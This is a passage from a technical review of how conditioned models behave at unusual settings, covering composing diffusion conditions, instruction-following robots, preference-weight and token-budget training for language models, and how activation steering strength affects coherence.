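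| Baseline variance | Learned scores, K = 1 | Learned scores, K = 256 | Exact scores, K = 1 | Exact scores, K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| 1.1 | 0.852 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

Correction helps or does little harm where the sources cover the result well. In the last row, correction removes most of the error when the scores are exact but more than triples it when they are learned.

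The third row shows why. The conditions are factorised, so there is nothing to correct, and with exact scores g is zero everywhere. For example, in the first number, S_A equals S₀, so they cancel and leave |S_B|² − |S_B|². Learned scores don't cancel exactly, so all of g is network error. Resampling then copies whichever particles that error happens to favour, and adding particles gives it more to select from.

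A moderate amount of correction can still help. In a harder test, each source was a mixture of bell curves and the result again lay outside the data. The error with learned scores fell from 3.96 with one particle to 2.17 with 16, then rose to 2.67 with 256. Combining separate models, one per condition, was mostly worse than combining the outputs of one shared network. With a baseline of 1 and no correction, separate models had an error of 0.76, about twice that of the shared network.

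Soiffer and colleagues also tested generated pictures of living rooms. When half or more of each condition's training images showed the relevant object and many showed both objects, correction with 16 particles reliably produced a couch with a painting, or a couch with a coffee table. In the out-of-distribution version, 95% of the baseline training images were empty rooms, 95% of the training images for each condition showed only that condition's object, and each of the other kinds of room made up about 1.7%. The generated pictures never showed a couch and a coffee table together, and they were badly warped.

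The missing tables are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. If the four kinds of room don't overlap, the formula gives rooms with only a couch a weight of 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95, rooms with only a table the same weight, and rooms with both 0.017. A perfect sampler would then show both objects about 1% of the time, although the researchers describe the target in this test as almost entirely rooms with both. The warping is a clearer sign of failure, since no training image looked like that.

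From these results, they conjecture that in some well-motivated settings, no technique applied only at sampling time can efficiently produce the right combination from an ordinary conditional diffusion model. They have not proved this, and their evidence comes from small examples. The conjecture does not cover models whose architecture or training is designed for combining conditions.

A model can still work when it has to use scores outside the well-trained region. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that even in ordinary image generation, the half-finished image leaves the region that training covered after a few steps. The network extrapolates from then on and still produces good pictures. Whether a new combination works must therefore depend on how the network extrapolates.

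### Combinations that do work

Bradley and colleagues assembled scenes with several objects from one-object images, which is evidence against a broad reading of the conjecture. This probably worked because every small patch of an image with four separate objects resembles patches seen in training. A network that scores each patch from its surroundings can therefore give good scores for a picture unlike any in training. A pair of numbers has no patches, so the two-number example may be unusually hard.

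In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested this idea in single models that receive the whole combination as their condition. Bradley trained the models on images of one to three objects, conditioned on the objects' locations, and then had them generate images with more than three.

| How the model received the locations | Most objects drawn, ordinary network | Most objects drawn, local network |
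|---|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 7 | Not tested |
| A grid marking one object at random | 2 | 9 |
| A list of coordinates | 3 | 9 |

In the model that reached seven objects, the score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby locations in the condition. In the two that failed, either distant locations also affected the score or the model did not respond to nearby ones. Bradley rebuilt the failing networks so that only nearby information could affect each pixel, and both reached nine objects without new training images. This is strong evidence that locality causes the generalisation, at least for objects in separate places. The theory shows that such local scores are equivalent to factorised structure within a single model.

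Ordinary models can also learn combinations from examples. Sethi and colleagues trained models on some pairings of colour and shape and tested them on the rest, using about 15,000 images in total each time. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, accuracy on new pairings was near 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. Adding more images of the same pairings gave no consistent benefit.

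Most other pairs of skills followed this pattern. When training covered a quarter of the combinations of position and rotation, the model drew only 6% of new combinations at the right angle, but at three-quarters it drew all of them correctly. Shape and number remained an exception, with only 10% of the shapes right even at three-quarters coverage, mostly because the model drew objects that touched each other.

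These results conflict less than they seem to with the failures Soiffer and colleagues found. These models had seen many conditions together, whereas the data in the two-number example show each condition only by itself, like the L-shaped set of robot commands described earlier.

*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen combinations levels off with longer training, and that a condition encoder which keeps the attributes separate helps only slightly. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that models trained to produce continuous values combine concepts better than models trained to choose from a fixed set of tokens.

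### One unfamiliar value can spoil the others

An out-of-range value for one condition can reduce a network's accuracy on others whose values are familiar, which implies that the network does not handle each condition separately. Sethi and colleagues tested a model that took size, position, shape and colour together. An out-of-range position lowered accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% and on size from 100% to 79.5%, although the requested shapes and sizes were familiar. Accuracy on colour stayed at 100%. An out-of-range size did not reduce accuracy on the other three conditions.

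*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024) found a related entanglement in a simpler task, drawing a blurred spot at a given horizontal and vertical position. When the training data covered one direction more often than the other, the models still learned the two together, which suggests they had not fully separated the two directions.

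### Familiar scene, unfamiliar instruction

A robot that follows written instructions can encounter a new combination of what it sees and what it is told. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They kept the simulated scenes from the models' training and gave the models new instructions that were feasible in those scenes, such as picking up an object that had previously been part of the background.

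| Model | Trained tasks completed | Trained tasks completed with no instruction | New instruction completed | Trained task completed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In these failures, the robot usually moved competently but finished the wrong task. The camera image was enough to identify the task in most training scenes, so the models could usually succeed in training without using the instruction. In one group of training tasks where the scene was always the same and only the instruction differed, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.9% of tasks with the instruction and 10% without it, so it can use language when training requires it.

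The familiar object also draws the models toward it. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one set of scenes, the average success rate on the same new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. So the models already had some of the skills they needed, but seeing the familiar object had kept them from using those skills.

Their remedy applies the guidance formula to finished movements, weighting the difference that the instruction makes by ω. The movement without an instruction comes from a separate model that receives only the images. With ω = 1.5, π0.5 completed 21.7% of the new tasks, up from 13.2%, and completed the old task instead in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. Larger values of ω made it do the old task even less often but eventually made its movements less accurate. Training one model with instructions randomly left out, as is usual for guidance in image generators, made performance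 worse. On one set of tasks, success fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, probably because the model learned to rely on the instruction even less.

A few examples of the missing combinations helped more. On a real robot arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. In 40 trials, ten on each of four alternative tasks, the model succeeded 3 times with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 times with one of each and 22 times with two. Adding guidance raised these totals to 8, 20 and 30.

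## Language models given preference weights and token budgets

A language model can receive a number as part of its prompt. Researchers have studied two kinds in some detail: preference weights, which set how much each of several aims should count, and token budgets, which set how long the model should reason. Without special training, a model responds only weakly to either.

### Training on preference weights

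Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question, along with a short description of each aim. Each aim has its own reward model, which scores the response. Reinforcement learning then maximises the weighted sum

w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

where w₁ is the weight on the first aim and r₁ is its score. A response that scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness earns 0.78 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but only 0.42 if the weights are swapped. Training draws new weights for each prompt, so the model earns more if it uses them.

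In one example, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the trained model listed animals. With equal weights, it also advised the user to check local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

Maximising a weighted sum does not always produce such gradual changes. Suppose a fisherman can catch one fish or gather one log per hour. If wood has a weight of 0.6, an hour of gathering earns 0.6 and an hour of fishing earns 0.4, so the best plan is to gather wood all day. The same plan is best at every weight above 0.5. He and colleagues saw this in a similar toy task, where policies trained on weighted sums mostly pursued one reward. Their method, MOC, therefore maximises

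c₁ × (weighted sum of rewards) − c₂ × max(0, D − φ),

where D is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights, and φ is the difference they tolerate. The software recalculates c₁ and c₂ during training to find an update that improves both terms, if one exists.

MOC was trained on 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and compared with three other methods. MORLHF trains a separate model on the weighted sum of rewards for each of five pairs of weights. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) converts the weights into target scores and writes them into the prompt, much like a return-conditioned policy. Rewarded Soups mixes the parameters of separately trained models. The table averages results over two pairs of aims, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness.

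| Method | Correct order (1 is perfect) | Spread of the results | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.52 | 12.2 |
| RiC | 0.85 | 1.31 | 8.0 |
| MORLHF | 1.00 | 1.08 | 7.9 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 | 1.01 | 7.5 |

The first column is a rank correlation, which measures whether raising a weight shifts the balance of rewards in the right direction. It can be 1 even if the model's behaviour barely changes, as long as every change goes in the right direction. Spread is the average distance between the rewards at different weights. Hypervolume measures how large a range of reward combinations the results match or beat.

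He and colleagues then tried four random sets of preference weights not used in training and saw no obvious loss of quality or control. This was an easy test, because every weight between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of a trained one. When training includes both 0 and 1, all valid weights are within the trained range.

### Which weights to train on

A training distribution can cover every valid preference weight but draw some too rarely for the model to learn them well. Most methods maximise the average reward over a fixed distribution of weights, so rarely drawn weights have little effect on training.

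Lee and colleagues compared three fixed distributions from the Dirichlet family, which has one adjustable number per aim. With two aims, settings of (1, 1) make every weight equally likely. The first weight falls below 0.1 or above 0.9 about 0.2% of the time with settings of (5, 5), which favour the middle, and about 41% of the time with (0.5, 0.5).

Of the three distributions, the middle-heavy one, (5, 5), was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model's results covered a much narrower range of trade-offs. Drawing more weights near the ends restored the range. For humour and helpfulness, a weight of 0.95 was probably close to out of range for the model trained with (5, 5), even though that distribution can in principle produce it.

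Designers do not know before training which weights will be difficult, so Lee and colleagues let the distribution change as the model learns. Their method, MAESTRO, solves

max over the model, min over α, of the average weighted reward,

where α stands for the Dirichlet settings. Before each update of the model, the software draws a few weights, scores the model's responses and changes each setting by

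αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η × gᵢ).

Here η is a step size, and gᵢ is negative if responses scored worse than average when aim i had a high weight. In that case αᵢ rises, and training draws high weights on that aim more often. Limits on α keep the distribution from collapsing onto a single trade-off. When updating α, the software replaces raw scores with each response's approximate rank in the batch, so that an aim with numerically larger scores does not dominate.

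MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of aims, and the gap was much larger for humour and helpfulness. On one of the two datasets of user questions, Lee and colleagues also measured how each method performed at its worst weights, and MAESTRO performed best. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models, one per pair of weights. However, the method searches for low scores, and a low score can also mean that a trade-off is hard for any model.

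A task can also have little trade-off for the preference weights to control. In one summarising task, the two reward models' scores were almost independent, so a summary could score well on both.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model on one pair of aims and tested it on the other pair, changing only the prompt. The trained model covered most of the range of trade-offs, four to five times as much as the original model, which barely changed its responses when given the same prompts. Training had therefore taught the model something about acting on stated weights that extended beyond the two aims it was trained on.

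### Mixing the parameters of separate models

Rewarded Soups trains one model for each aim, all from the same starting point, and averages their parameters. For two models with parameters θ_A and θ_B, a weight of w on the first aim gives

θ = θ_B + w × (θ_A − θ_B).

Mixing the parameters of two trained models produces intermediate models that were never tested during training. The method relies on behaviour changing smoothly as the parameters move in a straight line from one model to the other, which isn't guaranteed because the network has nonlinear layers. In tests by He and colleagues, the mixtures were in nearly the right order but covered a narrower range than MOC did.

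The formula resembles the one for guidance, and w can also take values outside 0 to 1. Both He et al. and Lee et al. ran Rewarded Soups only at weights from 0 to 1, so their results don't show how mixtures with weights outside that range behave.

A variant called Bone Soups trains its models on blends of the aims, such as 0.7 of one and 0.3 of the other, then adjusts how it mixes the models to compensate. If the adjustment exactly undoes the blending, a user who wants only the first aim gets 1.75 times the first model minus 0.75 times the second, because 1.75 × 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 1. Bone Soups was about as good as MAESTRO on humour and helpfulness, which is some indirect evidence that modest extrapolation of this kind can work. Its results depended noticeably on the choice of blend.

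### Asking for a number of tokens

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two models to keep their reasoning to a stated number of tokens while they solved school-level mathematics problems. The table shows how many reasoning tokens they used on average.

| Model | Asked for 256 | Asked for 512 | Asked for 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 433 | 667 | 735 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 397 | 479 | 565 |

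Both models used too many tokens when the budget was tight and too few when it was loose. A simple way to describe this is

tokens used = d + k × (tokens requested − d),

where d is the length at which the request and the response agree. A model that follows requests exactly has k = 1, and one that ignores them has k = 0. Over the whole range, k was about 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.2 for the larger model. Interpolating between the measurements puts d at about 690 and 460 tokens.

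Qwen3-8B's token use grew more slowly at larger budgets, however. The model used 234 more tokens when the requested budget rose from 256 to 512, but only 68 more when it rose from 512 to 1,024. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 92% at all three budgets, so longer reasoning helped little on these problems.

Stated budgets had even less effect on harder problems. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With no stated budget, the model used 27,300 tokens on average. Adding a sentence that stated a budget reduced the average to 23,400, whether the budget was 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. Mentioning a budget therefore shortened the output slightly, but the size of the budget apparently made no difference.

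The simulated piano-playing hands showed the same compression in their response to commanded loudness. The problem is a strong guide to how long a language model's reasoning should be, and ordinary training does little to make the model follow a number in the prompt instead.

### A request is not a cut-off

A model can exceed a token budget stated in its prompt, whereas a cut-off stops the output at a fixed number of tokens. In another run, Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and capped its whole output at 256 tokens. Every output reached the cap before the answer began, and accuracy was 8.4%. When the prompt only asked for 256 reasoning tokens, the model exceeded that budget on most problems, and accuracy was 92%.

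Budget forcing ends the reasoning at the token limit and then prompts the model for an answer. Zavidnyi and colleagues compared this with a plain cut-off at about 4,000 tokens. Budget forcing raised accuracy from 4% to 60% on graduate-level science questions, so the model had often found the answer long before it would have stopped. On AIME problems, accuracy rose only from 0.6% to 9.4%. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) found that, under strict limits, budget forcing was sometimes less accurate than skipping the reasoning, because the model had to guess from an unfinished argument.

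Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, studied seven models that write programs. The models sometimes spent all 32,000 available tokens on reasoning and never wrote any code, usually because the reasoning had fallen into a repeating loop. They compared asking the models to reason less with forcing them to move from reasoning to code. Asking helped some models a lot and others very little, while forcing the move gave more direct control.

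### Models trained on many budgets

Training can largely remove the compression. In L1, described at the start, Aggarwal and Welleck drew each budget at random, so the problem gave no clue to the required length. The model could avoid the length penalty only by using the budget it was given. They tested budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, all inside the trained range of 100 to 4,000. On mathematics problems, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length.

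Errors from outputs that are too long and too short partly cancel in that average, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced the root-mean-square error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets, probably because the model could no longer exceed its budget on hard problems.

The compression partly returned on unfamiliar kinds of task. The average length was off by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general-knowledge questions, where the largest errors came at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning helps little on such questions, so the outputs probably ended before reaching the budget. The extra training reduced these errors to 11% and 24%.

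At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was also 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing's, because L1 had learned to fit a complete argument within the budget. With larger budgets, it checked its work more, and words that signal self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512.

Many users want a maximum length, not an exact one. For them, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, with the reward

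(1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (budget − length) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is 0.0003, as in the first version, a correct answer earns 0.5 when it exactly uses up the budget, 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 when it is 1,000 tokens longer. This version often needed only half as many tokens as the first, since it could stop early on easy problems.

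Developers can also train on labelled recordings. *CtrlCoT* (2026) counts the tokens in each written solution and adds a request for about that many tokens to the prompt, much as Decision Transformer labels recordings with returns. The training data includes several solutions of different lengths for each problem to make the number informative.

### Budgets beyond the trained range

L1's length control was tested only within the range of budgets it was trained on, and later developers have tended to widen that range. *CODA* (2026) retrained L1 on budgets from 128 to about 10,000 tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with L1's rewards on five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

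*BudgetThinker* comes closer to testing outside the training range. Its reinforcement learning began with a budget of 6,000 tokens, which was then reduced to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. The table shows the percentage of answers to mathematics problems that finished within the budget after each stage.

| Budgets used in reinforcement learning | Tested at 2,000 | Tested at 4,000 | Tested at 6,000 | Tested at 10,000 |
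|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |

Before training included a 2,000-token budget, the model exceeded that budget on at least a third of problems. Adding the budget to training raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, although some of that gain may come from the extra training itself. The model did well with a 10,000-token budget throughout, but a larger maximum is easier to stay within, as with the robot arm's looser force limits.

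The budget-trained model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 25.6% to 28.9% when its budget increased from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens. The original model, without budget training, improved by almost exactly as much when the software raised its token limit by the same amount. So the trained model could still use the extra tokens, but the result does not show that it had learned to respond to a larger stated budget.

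None of these budgets was completely new to the model, because an earlier stage of supervised training had used solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, each labelled with its length rounded up to a multiple of 50. The special tokens also mark eighths of the budget, whatever its size, which may make an unfamiliar total easier to handle.

*E1* replaces the number of tokens with a relative level of effort. At maximum effort, the length adapts to the problem's difficulty, so the user does not have to guess how many tokens a hard problem needs.

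### A budget that never varied

Training with a single budget has a very different effect from training with many. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with a 4,000-token limit and a sentence stating that limit in every prompt. Removing the sentence after training raised the average length of its answers to AIME problems from 2,500 to 5,600 tokens and its accuracy from 38.3% to 52.2%. For a copy trained with a 16,000-token limit, removing the sentence raised the average length from 9,300 to 10,600 tokens and accuracy from 59.4% to 65.0%.

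The sentence therefore changed the length but did not set it accurately, and both copies stopped well short of the stated limit. Every training prompt had used the same number, so the copies had no examples of how length should change with it. The paper describes a shared cap of 64,000 tokens for these tests, but also describes the trained copies as cut off at the stated budget. If that cut-off applied during the tests as well as in training, it may explain part of the lost accuracy.

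The original model had averaged 27,300 tokens, so most of the shortening happened even without the sentence. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalisation and found it in three model families whose prompts never mentioned a limit. The table shows results on AIME problems for the original Qwen3.5-4B and a copy trained under an unstated limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Token limit in the test | Original model | Trained under an 8,000-token limit |
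|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A test at the training limit would show a large improvement but miss what happens at higher limits. Above 16,000 tokens, the trained model gains nothing from a higher limit, and the original overtakes it. The researchers also took a copy trained at 4,000 tokens and replaced the end of its reasoning with the word "Wait" to make it continue. It used about 2,600 more tokens on AIME problems but solved no more of them. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found the same pattern in a more extreme form when models trained with limits of 128 and 256 tokens were tested at 4,096. Those models had learned to answer with almost no reasoning.

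Zavidnyi and colleagues traced the effect to cut-off answers. Their standard training gives no reward to an answer that is cut off by the token limit, which discourages long reasoning on hard problems. When they made the model answer at the limit and rewarded correct answers, the loss at 64,000 tokens almost disappeared, but so did the gain at 8,000.

They also fine-tuned the original model on its own correct solutions, with no reinforcement learning. After training on solutions that had ended naturally within about 4,000 tokens, the model could still use more tokens than that, and it reached 83.0% at the 64,000-token limit. Training on solutions cut off at about 4,000 tokens and followed by a forced answer reduced it to 40.4%. Since the two sets had about the same maximum length, the damage came from examples whose reasoning stopped before it was finished, not from short examples alone.

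## Steering vectors at high strength

A steering vector changes a language model's activations as it generates text, whereas preference weights and token budgets reach the model through its prompt.

### Building and adding a vector

For each token, every layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. To steer towards a trait such as humour, researchers collect text in which the model shows the trait and text in which it doesn't. They record the activations h at one layer and subtract the averages:

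v = average h with the trait − average h without it.

While the model writes, the software replaces h with

h + α × v,

where α is the steering coefficient. A negative coefficient suppresses the trait.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in jokes and (1, 1) in plain prose. Then v is (2, 0). For a token with activations (1, 4), α = 1 gives (3, 4) and α = 5 gives (11, 4). If the first number rarely exceeds 5 even in jokes, the later layers have never processed a value like 11.

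A speed command or a token budget has a trained range, but most language models are trained without steering vectors, so every non-zero coefficient is new to the network in some sense. The activations themselves do have a usual range, though. If the steering vector is the average activation on jokes minus the average on plain prose, α = 1 moves a typical plain-prose activation to about where a typical joke's would be, and α = 5 moves it five times as far. Guidance weights above 1 exaggerate a learned difference in a similar way, but they act on the model's output, whereas later layers still have to process a steered activation.

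Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because the vectors differ in length. Doubling v and halving α changes nothing.

### Dose and response

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours, including writing in capitals, talking like a pirate, being neurotic, deceiving the user and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they derived a vector from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 200 examples, half of which encouraged the behaviour. They then added the vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100 on strength of the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

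Trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at large coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

Over all trials, coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If the steering average includes coefficients well past the best one, it overstates how much careful steering reduces coherence. It is also unclear which types of behaviour respond best to steering. When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient, personality traits peaked lower than personas such as pirates. But when they compared steering with prompting, personality traits scored 91 under steering and personas only 67. Public figures did badly in both experiments, probably because a vector can change a model's tone more easily than it can supply facts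 about the life of someone like Marie Curie.

The size of the gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (correlation −0.05), so designers can't determine a safe coefficient from the vector.

A single summary number can be misleading when a response rises and then falls. In one case in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the measured response was 0.995 at a dose of 30 and −0.005 at a dose of 43. An S-shaped curve fitted to the data put the half-effect dose at 37, where the behaviour was collapsing rather than emerging.

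### Amplifying and suppressing

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards and away from six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, probably because suppression moves the activations towards those of neutral text, which the model produces all the time. Too much suppression pushes the activations past that region, and coherence then falls too.

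Standard tests mostly failed to detect the loss of coherence. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the model's writing was incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly and only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, did not track coherence in Qwen2.5-7B and tracked it only roughly in Llama 3.1 8B.

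These tests probably miss the damage because a multiple-choice answer is too short for errors to build up, and because a model stuck repeating one phrase produces very predictable text, which can have a low perplexity.

### How strength changes the next word

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model that has learned its training probabilities perfectly and has no layers after the steered one. In this model, the probability of the next token z is proportional to

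p(z) × exp(α × M(z)),

where p(z) is the token's unsteered probability. M(z) is its average log-probability in contexts with the trait minus its average log-probability in contexts without it. This has the same form as the tilted distribution that guidance aims for.

Here is an example with three possible next words and a vector for joy.

| Coefficient | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) |
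|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% |

As the steering coefficient increases, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens follow this pattern, and that only those with the highest M keep becoming more likely. The combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to over 99.9%. At a coefficient of 4, the model stays on theme but writes little except "ecstatic".

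They also proved that, for small coefficients, the loss on the training data increases by about

½ × (variance of M) × α².

There is no term in α alone, so very weak steering costs almost nothing, and doubling a small coefficient quadruples the damage.

Real transformers have further layers and a final normalisation, which rescales h + αv to a standard size. As α grows, v makes up a growing share of the result, until the prompt no longer affects the next word. This matches the near-zero relevance that Bas and Novak measured at high coefficients. The same effect makes Decision Transformer respond in nearly the same way to different very large target returns.

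Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested steering on eleven language models. The probabilities of individual words rose and fell as predicted, and when models were steered toward joy with a coefficient of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter". As the coefficient increased, the concept's frequency in the text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except when punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

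An S-shaped curve never falls, so this theory does not by itself explain why graded trait expression does. The grader scores whole answers, and it may give a string of repeated words or dashes a low trait score.

### Leaving the region that later layers know

To separate what a model leans towards from how well it writes, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, took pairs of matching answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They defined

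- preference = log(P₊ / P₋)
- utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Suppose these are 6% and 2% without steering and 0.09% and 0.01% with strong steering. Preference has doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2, because the positive review is now nine times as likely as the negative one instead of three times. Utility has dropped from −2.4 to −6.9, because the model has become unlikely to write either review.

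Preference at first rose linearly with the coefficient, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined on both sides. Both patterns held for steering vectors, direct weight changes, and LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights).

To explain this, Xu, Wu and colleagues propose that ordinary inputs produce activations close to a thin, possibly curved region, called a manifold, and that the later layers decode activations reliably only near it. Formulas based on this idea fitted the curves closely, but that is weak evidence for the mechanism because other causes of gradual damage would produce similar curves. Experiments that change how steering moves the activation are a better test.

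### The norm of the activation

Adding a vector usually lengthens an activation as well as rotating it. *Angular Steering* (2025) argues for rotating it without changing its length, or norm. Transformers rescale their activations anyway, and the right additive coefficient depends heavily on the norm of the activations at a given layer.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested the roles of angle and norm separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models encoded the concepts studied, such as truthfulness and toxicity, almost entirely in the direction of the activation. A simple classifier did as well on activations scaled to norm 1 as on the originals, but performed close to chance when given only the norm.

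However, growth in the norm does not appear to cause the collapse. Scaling the activations back to their original length after ordinary steering made little difference. With every token turned to the same angle, keeping the norm fixed made the collapse worse at high strength. Letting the norm grow by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at the strongest setting and changed the effect on the target concept by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

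This may be because turning an activation at a fixed length shrinks the information it already holds. For example, if an activation of length 10 is at right angles to the steering direction, adding 10 units of the steering vector turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it to 14.1, but leaves its original component unchanged. Turning it by 45 degrees at a fixed length shrinks that component from 10 to 7.1. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that this leaves too little room for the other information the model needs.

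That can't be the whole explanation, because many transformer blocks normalise their input first and so receive the same numbers at either length. The length then matters only when a block adds its output back to the activation. Later blocks change a longer activation proportionally less, which may limit the effect of their reactions to an unfamiliar input.

### Straight lines and curved paths

A straight line between two familiar points can leave the familiar region if that region is curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) showed this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven possible answers lie in order around a loop.

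In one experiment, researchers moved a model's activation from one day of the week to another in 50 steps. The model's answer passed through the days in order when the activation followed a curve fitted through the average activations for the seven days. When it followed a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint the model sometimes gave unrelated words a higher probability than any single day. If the curve were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, so it would be roughly the same distance from all seven days.

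Months, letters and ages gave similar results. Distances along the fitted curve also matched differences in the model's answers better than straight-line distances did. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 along the straight line.

These experiments tested only values between familiar endpoints. They show that following a straight line can cause damage even within the range of the data, but they do not show that a curve can safely be extended past its last known point.

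*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing high strength. Its method converts an activation to new coordinates that include squares and products of the original numbers, takes a straight step in those coordinates, and converts the result back, which gives a curved path. On artificial data with adjustable curvature, when curvature was high, the method strayed about a third as far from the familiar region as straight steering did. It also beat a straight-line method on several traits in two small language models.

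Some of that gain may come from the conversion back rather than from curvature. The conversion rebuilds the activation from recorded ones, weighted by similarity, which probably keeps it close to them even when the coefficient is large. Simply limiting the size of the step might achieve some of the same benefit.

### Comparing methods at equal coherence

A method can get a higher trait score just by steering more strongly, which makes the text worse. Comparing methods at the same coefficient doesn't solve this, because a coefficient of 2 may have little effect with one vector and make the text incoherent with another. Researchers therefore increasingly compare trait scores at the same level of coherence.

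Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, use a target of 80 on a 100-point scale. On that scale, 50 means that the answer rambles and seems a bit confused, and 100 means that it shows clear understanding of the question. A false or unkind answer can still score 100. They find the right coefficient by binary search:

1. Start with a range from 0 to 10 and try the midpoint, 5.
2. If coherence is above 80, the model can take more steering, so keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half.
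3. Try the midpoint of the remaining range, and repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01 or a fixed number of steps is up.
4. Take the two results just above and just below a coherence of 80, and interpolate the trait score between them.

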